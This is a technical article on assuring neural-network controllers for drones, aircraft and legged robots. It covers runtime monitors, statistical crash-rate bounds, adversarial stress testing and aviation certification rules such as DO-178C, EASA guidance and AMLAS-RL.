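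The guarantee would be hard to transfer to motor commands because it applies to grid points, and the software rounds every other situation to the nearest one. Rounding may be acceptable for advice issued once a second, but in a feedback loop it can be enough to prevent the machine from settling. Suppose the scalar plant's controller uses the gain of 0.376 but first rounds x to the nearest 0.05. Errors below 0.025 then count as zero and produce no command, so they grow until they cross that threshold. The error keeps moving between about 0.01 and 0.03 and never settles, although the controller is correct at every grid point.

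The number of grid points also grows with the number of states as fast as the number of boxes in a verifier does, which rules out a full grid for a sixteen-state quadcopter. A designer who had a trusted motor command for every grid point would need the network only to save memory, since the network could never improve on the reference.

The network and the safety net still reproduce the reference exactly even when the aircraft is worn, but if the engines weaken, the reference may recommend a climb that the aircraft can no longer make.

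### What these guarantees cost

The case for built-in guarantees is strongest when a team changes its policy often. With a Simplex monitor, the same guarantee could cover the Delft racing networks M17 and M16, as well as a network from an unlucky seed. Performance would still vary, so the team would have to choose among training runs, but a bad choice would make laps slower without affecting stability or safety.

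After a hardware change such as new propellers, by contrast, the team can keep the network if it still flies well, but it must update the plant model, recompute the backup's region and check the filter again. Even the adaptive controller, which learns the plant's equations as it runs, assumes their general form. These designs therefore shift much of the proof from the weights to the model. This often helps, because a model has fewer parameters than a network and engineers can measure most of them. It doesn't help with effects that nobody has modelled, and a monitor that uses the same faulty position estimate as the network will have the same error.

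The effect on performance varies. The guaranteed disk margin came with a quarter less reward, whereas the learned term in the flight controller improved on the classical controller it was added to. Racing is probably the worst case for a monitor or filter. The fastest flight runs the motors at their limits, where a backup controller has the least thrust in reserve and the smallest region of attraction. A cautious monitor would therefore interrupt the network during the manoeuvres where end-to-end control is supposed to gain time.

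Some of these designs also give up end-to-end control. The adaptive controller and the network with the disk margin still turn measurements directly into actuator commands. In the flight controller by Pries and Ryll, the network only adjusts a desired acceleration, and conventional loops do the rest. A Simplex system is end-to-end until the monitor intervenes. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), such monitoring aims to limit what the learned controller may do, without making the controller itself verifiable. An engineer who wants to know whether the network alone would keep the drone stable still has to analyse or test the network.

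## Statistical testing: what crash-free runs can show

Most developers test a learned controller by running it many times, usually in a simulator, and counting the crashes. If it never crashes in these runs, probability theory gives an upper limit on its crash rate. That limit is often surprisingly high, and it no longer applies once someone retrains the network or changes the machine, or the machine wears.

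### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a single run ends in a crash. If the runs are independent, the probability that n runs in a row all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the crash rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A network with a crash rate above about 3/n would crash at least once in more than 95% of tests of n independent runs, so a crash-free test gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the crash rate. With one crash in n runs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two crashes to about 6.3/n.

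In the racing experiment by Ferede and colleagues, two of the networks trained for the 3-inch drone flew it in 1,000 simulated runs without a crash, and every run lasted the full 12 seconds. The upper bound on the crash rate is therefore 0.3% per run, or about 0.9 crashes per flight hour over the 3.3 hours flown. The true rate may be far lower, but 3.3 hours of flight is too little to show that.

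The real flights provide much weaker evidence. Each network made three flights without crashing, which is compatible with a crash rate as high as 63% per flight. Zero crashes in 36 seconds of flying gives an upper bound of about 300 crashes an hour.

The same rule gives a strong result for convergence in a simulated model. Li, Zhong and colleagues simulated a million quadrotor motions, and all of them converged. If they drew the starting states independently, the rule limits the share of starting states that fail to converge in the model to about three in a million.

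### Aviation targets

*Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration* (2025) lists the failure rates that aviation accepts for major, hazardous and catastrophic failures. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the rate for minor ones. The rule of three converts each rate into the failure-free hours needed to demonstrate it.

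| Severity | Accepted rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The racing bound of 0.9 per hour is 900 million times the catastrophic target. Nobody expects a small racing drone to meet that target, but a learned controller on a large passenger aircraft might have to. Even a fleet of a thousand aircraft would need to fly continuously for about 340 years without a failure to demonstrate that it does, and a single failure would increase that time by more than half.

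Simulation could supply the required flight hours. A thousand computers, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, would finish in about four months. The result would depend almost entirely on whether the simulator was accurate to one failure in a billion hours.

The comparison is a little unfair to neural networks, because aviation does not test conventional flight software this way either. Pai explains that the guidelines rely on a rigorous development process and deliberately do not assign software a failure probability. But Pai expects regulators to set numerical targets for machine-learned components.

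### What the bound assumes

The bound applies only to the weights that flew the test, so retraining sets the count of successful runs back to zero.

Test conditions also have to occur as often as they will in service. *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (2026) tested a learned motion controller in simulation, with 30 trials for each combination of movement and terrain. When running, the robot always succeeded on flat ground but succeeded only 30% of the time on steps 15 centimetres high. If such steps made up 1% of its runs in service and the rest were flat, it would fail in 0.7% of runs, and if they made up 10%, it would fail in 7%. The paper's overall success rate of 94% on uneven terrain likewise depends on its mix of tests. Even the perfect score on flat ground only puts an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate there, because it comes from 30 trials.

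The Delft runs all began close to hover, with a speed of at most 0.5 m/s along each axis and at most 20 degrees of roll or pitch. They therefore provide no bound for a drone that another drone hits at full speed.

Wear changes a machine's operating conditions even though the controller's weights stay the same. Suppose an engineer tests the two-neuron controller from the section on Lyapunov proofs from 1,000 random starting errors between −0.45 and 0.45. Every run converges, because a new machine recovers from any error below 0.5. Once the actuator has lost 30% of its strength, the limit drops to 0.35, and 22% of the same starting states diverge. The 0.3% bound on the failure rate was correct only for the new machine. Pai also warns about drift in operating conditions and recommends considering how long they are likely to stay stable.

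It is easy to overestimate how independent test runs are. A thousand flights with one drone sample the factory's output only once. If one drone in ten has a faulty motor, there is a 90% chance that the test drone has a sound one and the fault never appears in any of the flights.

Pai gives an example in which dependence between errors matters. A network looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis, and the software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 images. The target is to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. If the network missed the sign in 10% of images and its errors were independent, the software would fail to confirm the sign about 5 times in 100,000. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent samples are enough to estimate the network's miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points. But successive images show the same sign under similar conditions.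 If whatever hides the sign in one image hides it in all twelve, the software misses it 10% of the time, which is 500 times the target. Pai therefore assumes independence only to set the requirement, and says that the tests must use realistically dependent data.

For simulated runs, the simulator also has to match the machine. New motors or propellers break that match. The two networks that never crashed on the 3-inch drone crashed almost every time on the 5-inch one.

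The simulator can also be a neural network that replaces the physics equations. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines such simulators for a four-legged robot. A second network predicts when the robot falls, so a crash-free record is only as reliable as that network's predictions. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch and then used to train policies produced policies that fell or stood still in an ordinary physics simulator. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of a published learned simulator. All 18 predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them still produced policies that failed. Singh built the physics simulator by hand and used no real robot, so these results compare the learned simulators with another model, not with reality.

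### A stability guarantee from finite data

Han and colleagues propose a theorem that would give a probability of stability from a finite number of runs, without a model of the plant. They use mean square stability, which requires the average squared distance from the target to go to zero whenever the system starts close enough to it.

Let c(s) be the squared distance of state s from the target, capped at a maximum c̄. The method needs a Lyapunov function L that lies between α₁c and α₂c, where α₁ and α₂ are positive constants. At each step of each run, the engineer calculates

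ΔL = L(next state) − L(state) + α₃·c(state),

which is negative if L has fallen by enough. Suppose that there are M runs of T steps each, and that the average of all these values is at most −ε. If the runs also satisfy

T ≥ (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−ν)),

the theorem states that the loop is stable with a probability of at least

1 − exp( −2M·[(ε − 2b₁T^(ν−1)) / b₂]² ),

where b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)c̄ and b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)c̄.

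The theorem assumes that the distribution of states settles into a single long-run distribution and that the starting states cover a whole neighbourhood of the target. It also assumes that the differences between the distribution at each step and the long-run one add up to no more than 2T^ν over T steps, for some ν between 0 and 1. This last assumption is hard to check because ν is a property of the unknown loop, and a finite set of runs cannot determine it.

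If the conditions held, confidence would rise quickly with more runs. Reaching 95% confidence would take 150 runs if the value inside the square brackets were 0.1, and 15,000 if it were 0.01. Longer runs would also help by shrinking the term that contains T.

The two conditions on the data contradict each other, so the theorem as stated never certifies any controller. Adding up the values of ΔL along a run cancels the intermediate values of L, leaving the last value minus the first, plus the terms with c. Since L is never negative and never exceeds α₂c̄, the average of ΔL cannot be lower than −α₂c̄/T, so ε can be at most α₂c̄/T. But the condition on the length of the runs requires ε to be at least (α₂ + α₃)c̄·T^ν/T, which is always larger.

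With ε = 0.0001 and the paper's other listed values, each run would need more than 150,000 steps, but the experiments used 250.

A better inequality would probably not fix this. Once a loop has settled into its long-run behaviour, L neither rises nor falls on average, so the stability condition means that the average distance from the target is exactly zero. Finite data can show that an average is small, but not that it is zero. A realistic statistical claim is that the machine stays within a stated distance of the target in a stated share of runs.

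Han and colleagues also derive a training algorithm from the theorem, and the experiment supports the algorithm better. They trained a controller to balance a pole on a simulated cart and bring the cart back to the centre from up to a metre away. They give no success rates, but in the motions they plot, the controller trained with their algorithm did both from several starting points. The one trained with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, left the cart off-centre and the pole oscillating.

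### Searching for failures

Random tests spend most of their runs on easy conditions. Falsification instead searches for a starting state or a disturbance that makes the controller violate a requirement:

1. Express the requirement as a score that is positive when the run meets it and negative when it does not. For a drone that must stay within a metre of its target, the score could be 1 minus the largest distance in metres.
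2. Simulate a run and calculate its score.
3. Use the scores so far to choose conditions that are likely to give a lower one.
4. Repeat until the score is negative or the budget runs out.

A numerical optimiser usually carries out the third step. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) instead uses a large language model, which is given the names of the signals. For example, one benchmark requires a car's speed to stay at or below 120 for 20 seconds, and knowing which input is the throttle can help in choosing what to try. On 14 of 21 benchmark requirements, the language model needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools. On six, it typically found a violation in the first simulation.

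Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the disturbances, with a reward that favours probable routes to failure (*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026). A much simpler stress test increases one disturbance until the controller fails. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) automates this test for wind and payload.

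An adversary sometimes makes only a modest difference. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) tested a learned aircraft controller in 1,000 simulated trials with random model errors and 1,000 with errors that an adversary chose. The largest deviation from the path averaged 6.50 metres with random errors and 8.02 metres with the adversary's errors, an increase of 23%, but the controller had already trained against an adversary.

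Without such training, the difference can be large. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested a walking controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with four standard kinds of push. The robot did not fall once in 1,000 simulated trials. They then trained an adversary that could push no harder than the standard tests but could time its pushes to the robot's movements, and it made the robot fall every time. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot by joystick, and only three succeeded.

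Both results are correct. The 1,000 trials put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate under random pushes, while the adversary found sequences that random pushes would almost never produce. Wind does not respond to how a robot's legs are moving, so the adversary's success rate does not estimate the failure rate in service either.

A second controller, from a team that won an underground robotics competition, was harder to topple. Shi and colleagues let the adversary change the robot's speed commands, add errors of up to 3 degrees to its measured orientation, and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to its feet. The adversary again made the robot fall in simulation. An attack using only the commands and orientation errors also worked on the physical robot. When the errors were limited to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in simulation and in reality. The robot's own state estimator had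 errors of almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground, so errors of that size are realistic, though the adversary's timing may not be. Neither controller is strictly end-to-end, because conventional loops still drive the joints.

Tests on real machines are too expensive for searches of this length. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use a simulator to choose which expensive tests to run. Their method corrects the simulator's predictions with the results so far, relies on them less where they correlate poorly with those results, and spreads the tests over different conditions. On the Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, they allowed 30 tests, 10 random and 20 chosen by the method, and counted a test as a failure if the average error in following the speed command exceeded 0.7. About 60% of the tests were failures,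 compared with 50% for an earlier search method, a difference within the noise of the two repetitions. However, 20% of the tests were severe failures, with errors above 1.0, and the earlier method found none.

### When a search finds nothing

The main weakness of a search that finds no failures is that it may have missed them, as the earlier method missed severe failures. Shi and colleagues saw this several times. On the competition-winning controller, adversaries that could use only commands, only orientation errors or only forces all failed, while every combination of two succeeded. In another comparison, an adversary designed to minimise the controller's own reward learned to make the robot walk badly but never made it fall. Anyone who had run only one of these unsuccessful searches could have concluded that the controller was safe.

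A search can also miss a failure that lies within its range. Suppose a network gives a badly wrong command in a band that covers 0.1% of the starting states, and the loop converges normally on either side. A thousand random runs have a 37% chance of missing the band. A search guided by scores may do no better, because the scores near the band are normal. A reachability proof would have to account for the band.

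The rule of three does not apply to the runs of a search, because the search chooses its conditions instead of drawing them as they occur in service. A thousand attacks that fail to cause a crash therefore do not show that the crash rate in service is below 0.3%.

Searches are still useful because they work on detailed simulators that no verifier can handle, and a single failure is enough to disprove a claim of safety in that simulator. They can also rank controllers. Shi and colleagues reduced the adversary's maximum force until the robot stayed up. They found that training with random pushes raised the force needed to topple it, and that further training against an adversary raised it again.

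A search that finds no failures is more convincing if the same method has already found failures in a similar controller. After Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the competition-winning controller with the adversary present 5% of the time, a newly trained adversary could no longer topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The controller still followed commands about as well as before. They deliberately fine-tuned the simpler controller against sideways pushes from one direction only, and a new adversary toppled the robot with pushes from the other side. Engineers therefore need to repeat both the search and the random tests after each repair.

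## Assurance arguments and certification

Before an aircraft with a learned controller can carry passengers, an aviation authority has to accept that the controller's tests, margins and proofs are sufficient. For conventional flight software, developers usually follow DO-178C, an industry standard under which they trace the code to written requirements.

### From requirement to code

The process runs roughly as follows:

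1. Engineers work out what would happen if the function failed and assign it a development assurance level, or DAL. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor ones.
2. They write requirements for the function and refine them until a programmer can implement them without further design decisions.
3. Programmers write the code and record which requirement each part implements.
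4. Testers check every requirement, then measure how much of the code those tests executed. If some code never ran, they have to find out why.

Suppose a drone's height loop must stay stable when its motors lose 40% of their strength. For the PID controller from the first section, this requirement is an inequality in three gains, 0.6·k_p·k_d > m·k_i. The gains are named constants in the code, so a reviewer can check the inequality with a calculator.

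With the Delft racing network, the process fails at step 2. Programmers can trace and test each line of the code, which only multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function. But the drone's behaviour depends on 9,924 weights that nobody derived from a requirement. A reviewer can't tell which weights keep the drone stable with weak motors, or which would have to change if the requirement rose to 50%. The European Union's aviation safety agency likewise warned in a conference paper (EASA, 2026) that a "flow-down of requirements" may not fully describe how learned systems behave.

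The coverage check in step 4 also loses most of its value. A network with tanh units has no branches in its code, so a single test input executes every line. With ReLU units, a few inputs may be enough to switch each of the 192 hidden units on and off, but those units have 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, possible on-off combinations.

### European rules in December 2026

EASA replaces the tracing of requirements to weights with learning assurance, meaning evidence about the training data, the training process and the finished model. It developed the idea in its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024 as Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI. Christensen and colleagues describe the resulting process as W-shaped because it adds model training and checking phases to the usual V of design and testing. Developers must quantify how well the model generalises and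 verify it against its requirements.

Issue 02 is not binding, and EASA says it is neither definitive nor detailed guidance. The binding rules are still being prepared, and reinforcement learning will be covered late in that process.

| Document | Date | Reinforcement learning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Not covered | Non-binding guidance |
| NPA 2025-07, proposed detailed specifications | 10 November 2025 | Left for later | Comments closed in March 2026 |
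| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Added | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983, joint industry standard | Target 31 December 2026 | Separate gap analysis due in June 2027 | Draft |

EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 responds to the safety requirements in the EU's AI Act. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposal. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

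Proposed Issue 03 is the first version of the concept paper to cover reinforcement learning. It also adds systems that operate with little or no human involvement, which EASA calls Level 3. EASA's announcement describes this scope but gives no specific requirements for rewards, simulators or the stability of the control loop.

The industry standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's page for its AI working group, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft due on 31 December. The separate gap analysis for reinforcement learning suggests that the first edition will not fully cover controllers trained with that method.

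The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in July 2024, but the roadmap has no long list of objectives like EASA's. Where existing rules don't fit a novel design, the FAA sets special conditions for that aircraft. The applicant therefore negotiates what evidence is enough, and later applicants may have to do the same. EASA can also apply its concept paper to individual projects while the general rules are unfinished, which narrows the difference between the two regulators.

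### The operational design domain

Learning assurance depends heavily on the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the learned component has to work. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, explains that EASA treats this domain as a proxy for traceability. Engineers can show that the conditions were within the declared limits, although they can't show which rule produced a command. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes how to derive the domain from a concept of operations, which sets out how people will use the aircraft.

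For a flight controller, the domain has to specify the plants, starting states and disturbances that the stability claim covers. A list of separate ranges may miss unusual combinations, as it would have with Delft's 3-inch drone. The domain can also include quantities that nobody measures in flight. If it requires motors to have at least 80% of their original strength, there has to be a way to detect when one falls to 75%.

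Christensen and colleagues report that EASA expects evidence of stable and robust model behaviour across the whole domain, but the word "stable" can cause confusion. In machine learning, a stable model is usually one whose output changes little when its input changes slightly. This is a property of the network alone and doesn't imply a stable control loop, so a developer could show that a model is stable even though the aircraft it controls oscillates. On the scalar plant x′ = 1.2x + u, for example, a policy with a gain of 0.042 is 17 times less sensitive to its input than one with a gain of 0.716, but the first loop diverges and the second converges.

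EASA's levels of automation describe the role of the human user, so they don't settle the matter either. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 it can act under human oversight. A pilot in charge of an aircraft whose network issues 500 motor commands a second cannot review each one. Overriding the network means switching to another controller, which must itself be stable.

### AMLAS-RL on a delivery vehicle

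*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, presents a more detailed method for reinforcement learning. It adapts AMLAS, an existing procedure for building safety arguments about machine learning. Each of the six stages in AMLAS produces evidence and a written argument that the evidence supports. The paper demonstrates the new version, AMLAS-RL, on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones. A network reads 48 range sensors and sets the speed of the vehicle's two wheels.

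Stage 1 sets the safety requirements. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions. None of these requirements is about stability, which hardly matters here because a run ends when the vehicle arrives. For a hovering drone, engineers would add a stability requirement at this stage, such as returning to within 5 centimetres of its target after any gust up to a stated strength.

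In stage 2, engineers translate the requirements into terms that suit the learned component. Imrie and colleagues leave theirs unchanged because the network controls the whole vehicle, but they note that the limits on collisions and unsafe zones conflict with reaching the goal. For the drone, engineers would use this stage to specify the range of masses and motor strengths, the starting states, and the required gain and delay margins.

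Stage 3 normally produces datasets, but AMLAS-RL replaces them with a training plan, an internal test plan, and a verification plan that a separate team writes and keeps from the developers. The simulator has to be accurate and cover the operating conditions. Imrie and colleagues consider theirs a perfect match, which is reasonable for a vehicle that exists only in simulation. A drone developer would have to justify how the simulator models motor lag and the signal delays that caused problems for some RAPTOR drones.

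In stage 4, the developers choose a reward, train the network and test it. The reward increases as the vehicle approaches the goal, with penalties of 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The printed formula has a sign error: it subtracts a cost of −10, so a collision would add 10 to the reward. The vehicle's low collision rate suggests that the actual program was correct, but a reviewer of the development log should catch such a discrepancy. A team training a drone could also compute eigenvalues and delay margins for every candidate network at this stage and use them to choose among candidates with similar scores.

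Stage 5 is independent verification. The second team ran 500 random trials and 250 that began close to the obstacle. It also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle, and a model checker used that model to calculate the same quantities.

| Measure | Required | Developers' test | Random trials | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
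| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collisions | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally meets its requirements but fails two of them when it starts near the obstacle. They recommend returning to stage 3.

The general result is weaker than that. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of 57%. If the true rate were 60.8%, the team would need about 10,000 trials to show with 95% confidence that it exceeds 60%. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the table gives averages, and many missions could be over 20 steps even if the average is 15.5. The printed formulas for the model checker also swap the codes for arrival and collision, so the first formula requires the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions, although the reported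 results use the intended meaning.

Most evidence of stability, including margin measurements, Lyapunov proofs and reachability analysis, would enter at stage 5. For a drone, a useful equivalent of the trials near the obstacle is to start it near the edge of its region of attraction with a weakened motor.

Stage 6 tests the network in the complete system and logs erroneous behaviour. The log has to record sequences of states, because a single bad command may reveal little. The vehicle never reached this stage. For a drone, the log should include motor commands as well as the flight path, since feedback can hide a worn actuator's effect on the path.

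AMLAS-RL specifies where each piece of evidence belongs and who should produce it, but not how large a delay margin is enough or whether a proof about a simplified model can replace flight tests. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot, which will also test how well they can justify using a simulator.

### The functions closest to approval

The learned functions closest to approval mostly advise people or interpret images. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional assurance processes up to DAL C for a few applications, including a network that recognises runway signs. EASA's Issue 02 includes worked examples of a visual landing guidance system and an automatic taxiing system developed with Boeing. Ryan reports that the ten finalists in a competition EASA held in September 2026 included an aid to crew decisions,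 a tool for analysing safety reports and an assistant for certification engineers.

None of these closes an inner control loop. Automatic taxiing comes closest, but TaxiNet's steering law is hand-written.

Neural networks have helped close inner loops on research aircraft for twenty years. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes test flights between 2006 and 2008 in which a network that kept learning in flight supplemented a conventional controller. The network notably improved pitch control when the experimenters simulated structural damage. With control-surface faults, pitch response sometimes improved slightly, but the pilot and the controller occasionally produced roll oscillations together. Unpredictable behaviour in unexpected conditions was one of the project's main difficulties.

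Some designers therefore try to keep the learned part out of the certification argument. *Reinforcement Learning for Null-Space Exploitation in Pseudo-Inverse Control Allocation* (2026) uses the fact that many aircraft have more actuators than they need. Take two motors that together have to produce a thrust ν. A conventional formula gives each motor half, and a network may shift an amount w from one to the other, for example to save energy:

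u₁ = ν/2 + w, u₂ = ν/2 − w.

The total is ν whatever the network does, so the certification argument only has to cover the conventional formula.

This separation depends on healthy actuators. If the first motor delivers only 80% of its command, the total thrust becomes 0.9ν − 0.2w, so the learned term now affects it. If the network chooses w in response to the aircraft's motion, stability again depends on how training turned out. The paper raises a related problem with its own version of the method, where corrections add up over time and can drift towards the actuators' limits.

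*Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) compares a fully learned controller with a conventional three-loop autopilot whose gains a network adjusts. The autopilot performed worse, but engineers could restrict its gains to values with adequate linear margins and then follow much the same certification procedure as today. According to the paper, a nonlinear loop can pass these linear checks and still be unstable, especially at hypersonic speeds. Rapid changes in gain are another risk, because a loop with several states can become unstable when a network switches between gains that would each be stable if held fixed.

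### Balancing robots and cars

Cutting the power is a safe response to a fault in many machines, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls, possibly onto someone. The international standards project ISO 25785-1 therefore covers industrial mobile robots whose stability depends on active control. For such a robot, a safety argument that relies on an emergency stop is incomplete, because the balance controller has to keep working until the robot has sat down or reached another stable posture.

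The US standard for electronic stability control in road vehicles, FMVSS 126, already tests closed-loop behaviour directly. It includes a sharp swerve at 80 kilometres per hour. One second after the steering returns to centre, the car's turning rate must be no more than 35% of its earlier peak, and after 1.75 seconds no more than 20%. The test does not depend on how the controller works, so a manufacturer could apply the test unchanged to a neural network. However, it covers only one kind of manoeuvre, and a car that kept swaying at 15% of the peak rate could pass.

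ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, concerns the development process. Imrie and colleagues note that conventional standards such as this have not addressed the particular features of machine learning, and that other researchers have proposed changes to ISO 26262 to accommodate it.

### Retrained networks and new parts

When programmers change conventional software, recorded links between requirements and code show which requirements the change affects, and testers repeat the relevant tests. Retraining changes almost every weight, so this analysis cannot narrow the effects to a few requirements. The requirements, test plans, validated simulator and code that runs the network can be reused, but the earlier closed-loop evidence does not apply to the retrained network.

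Repeated retraining also weakens the verification tests. If the vehicle's true success rate near the obstacle were 57.6%, below the required 60%, it would still have a 24% chance of passing a 250-trial test. If the developers retrained it five times without improving it, the chance that at least one version passed would be about 75%. A verification team should therefore count failed attempts and demand stronger evidence after each one.

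Fitting a new motor changes the control loop but not the network or its code, so a review of software changes won't detect it. Engineers have to catch the change at the level of the whole aircraft, by checking whether the new motor falls within the operational design domain. If it does, and the existing evidence covers the whole domain, that check may be enough.

Wear doesn't trigger a review, because nobody files a change request when a motor gradually loses 20% of its thrust. EASA expects evidence of change management over a system's life, and it suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect declining performance after deployment. A controller that keeps learning in flight gets a new set of weights with every update, so the FAA's roadmap treats "learned" systems, whose weights are fixed, separately from "learning" ones.

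### Whether existing processes can stretch

Experts disagree about how much of the current certification system can stay in place. Christensen and colleagues consider standard methods insufficient above DAL C and call for dedicated frameworks for those levels. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project, also recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. It describes autonomous flight control as a promising application that engineers do not yet know how to certify with confidence.

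A network with frozen weights is normally deterministic. On the same computer, it gives the same command for the same input every time, so testers can repeat its failures and verifiers can analyse it. Non-determinism is a common argument for new certification processes, and EUROCAE describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. The argument is weaker than it sounds because that description is true of training but not normally of the frozen network.

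Control also has an advantage over image recognition because engineers can state requirements such as a delay margin or region of attraction in numbers, whereas nobody can fully specify what a runway sign looks like. Conventional gains, like network weights, don't always follow directly from requirements. An optimiser may produce the gains, and engineers then check the margins at many flight conditions. They could check a small network that receives the aircraft's state using the same method, but they would need additional evidence that it behaves well between those conditions.

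The level of assurance required makes certification difficult. Loss of control on a passenger aircraft would usually be catastrophic, which calls for DAL A. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 03 would let applicants reduce the required level by one step if a system makes flying safer overall, but not where a failure would be catastrophic. An end-to-end controller for a passenger aircraft would therefore have to meet DAL A even if it prevented more accidents than it caused.
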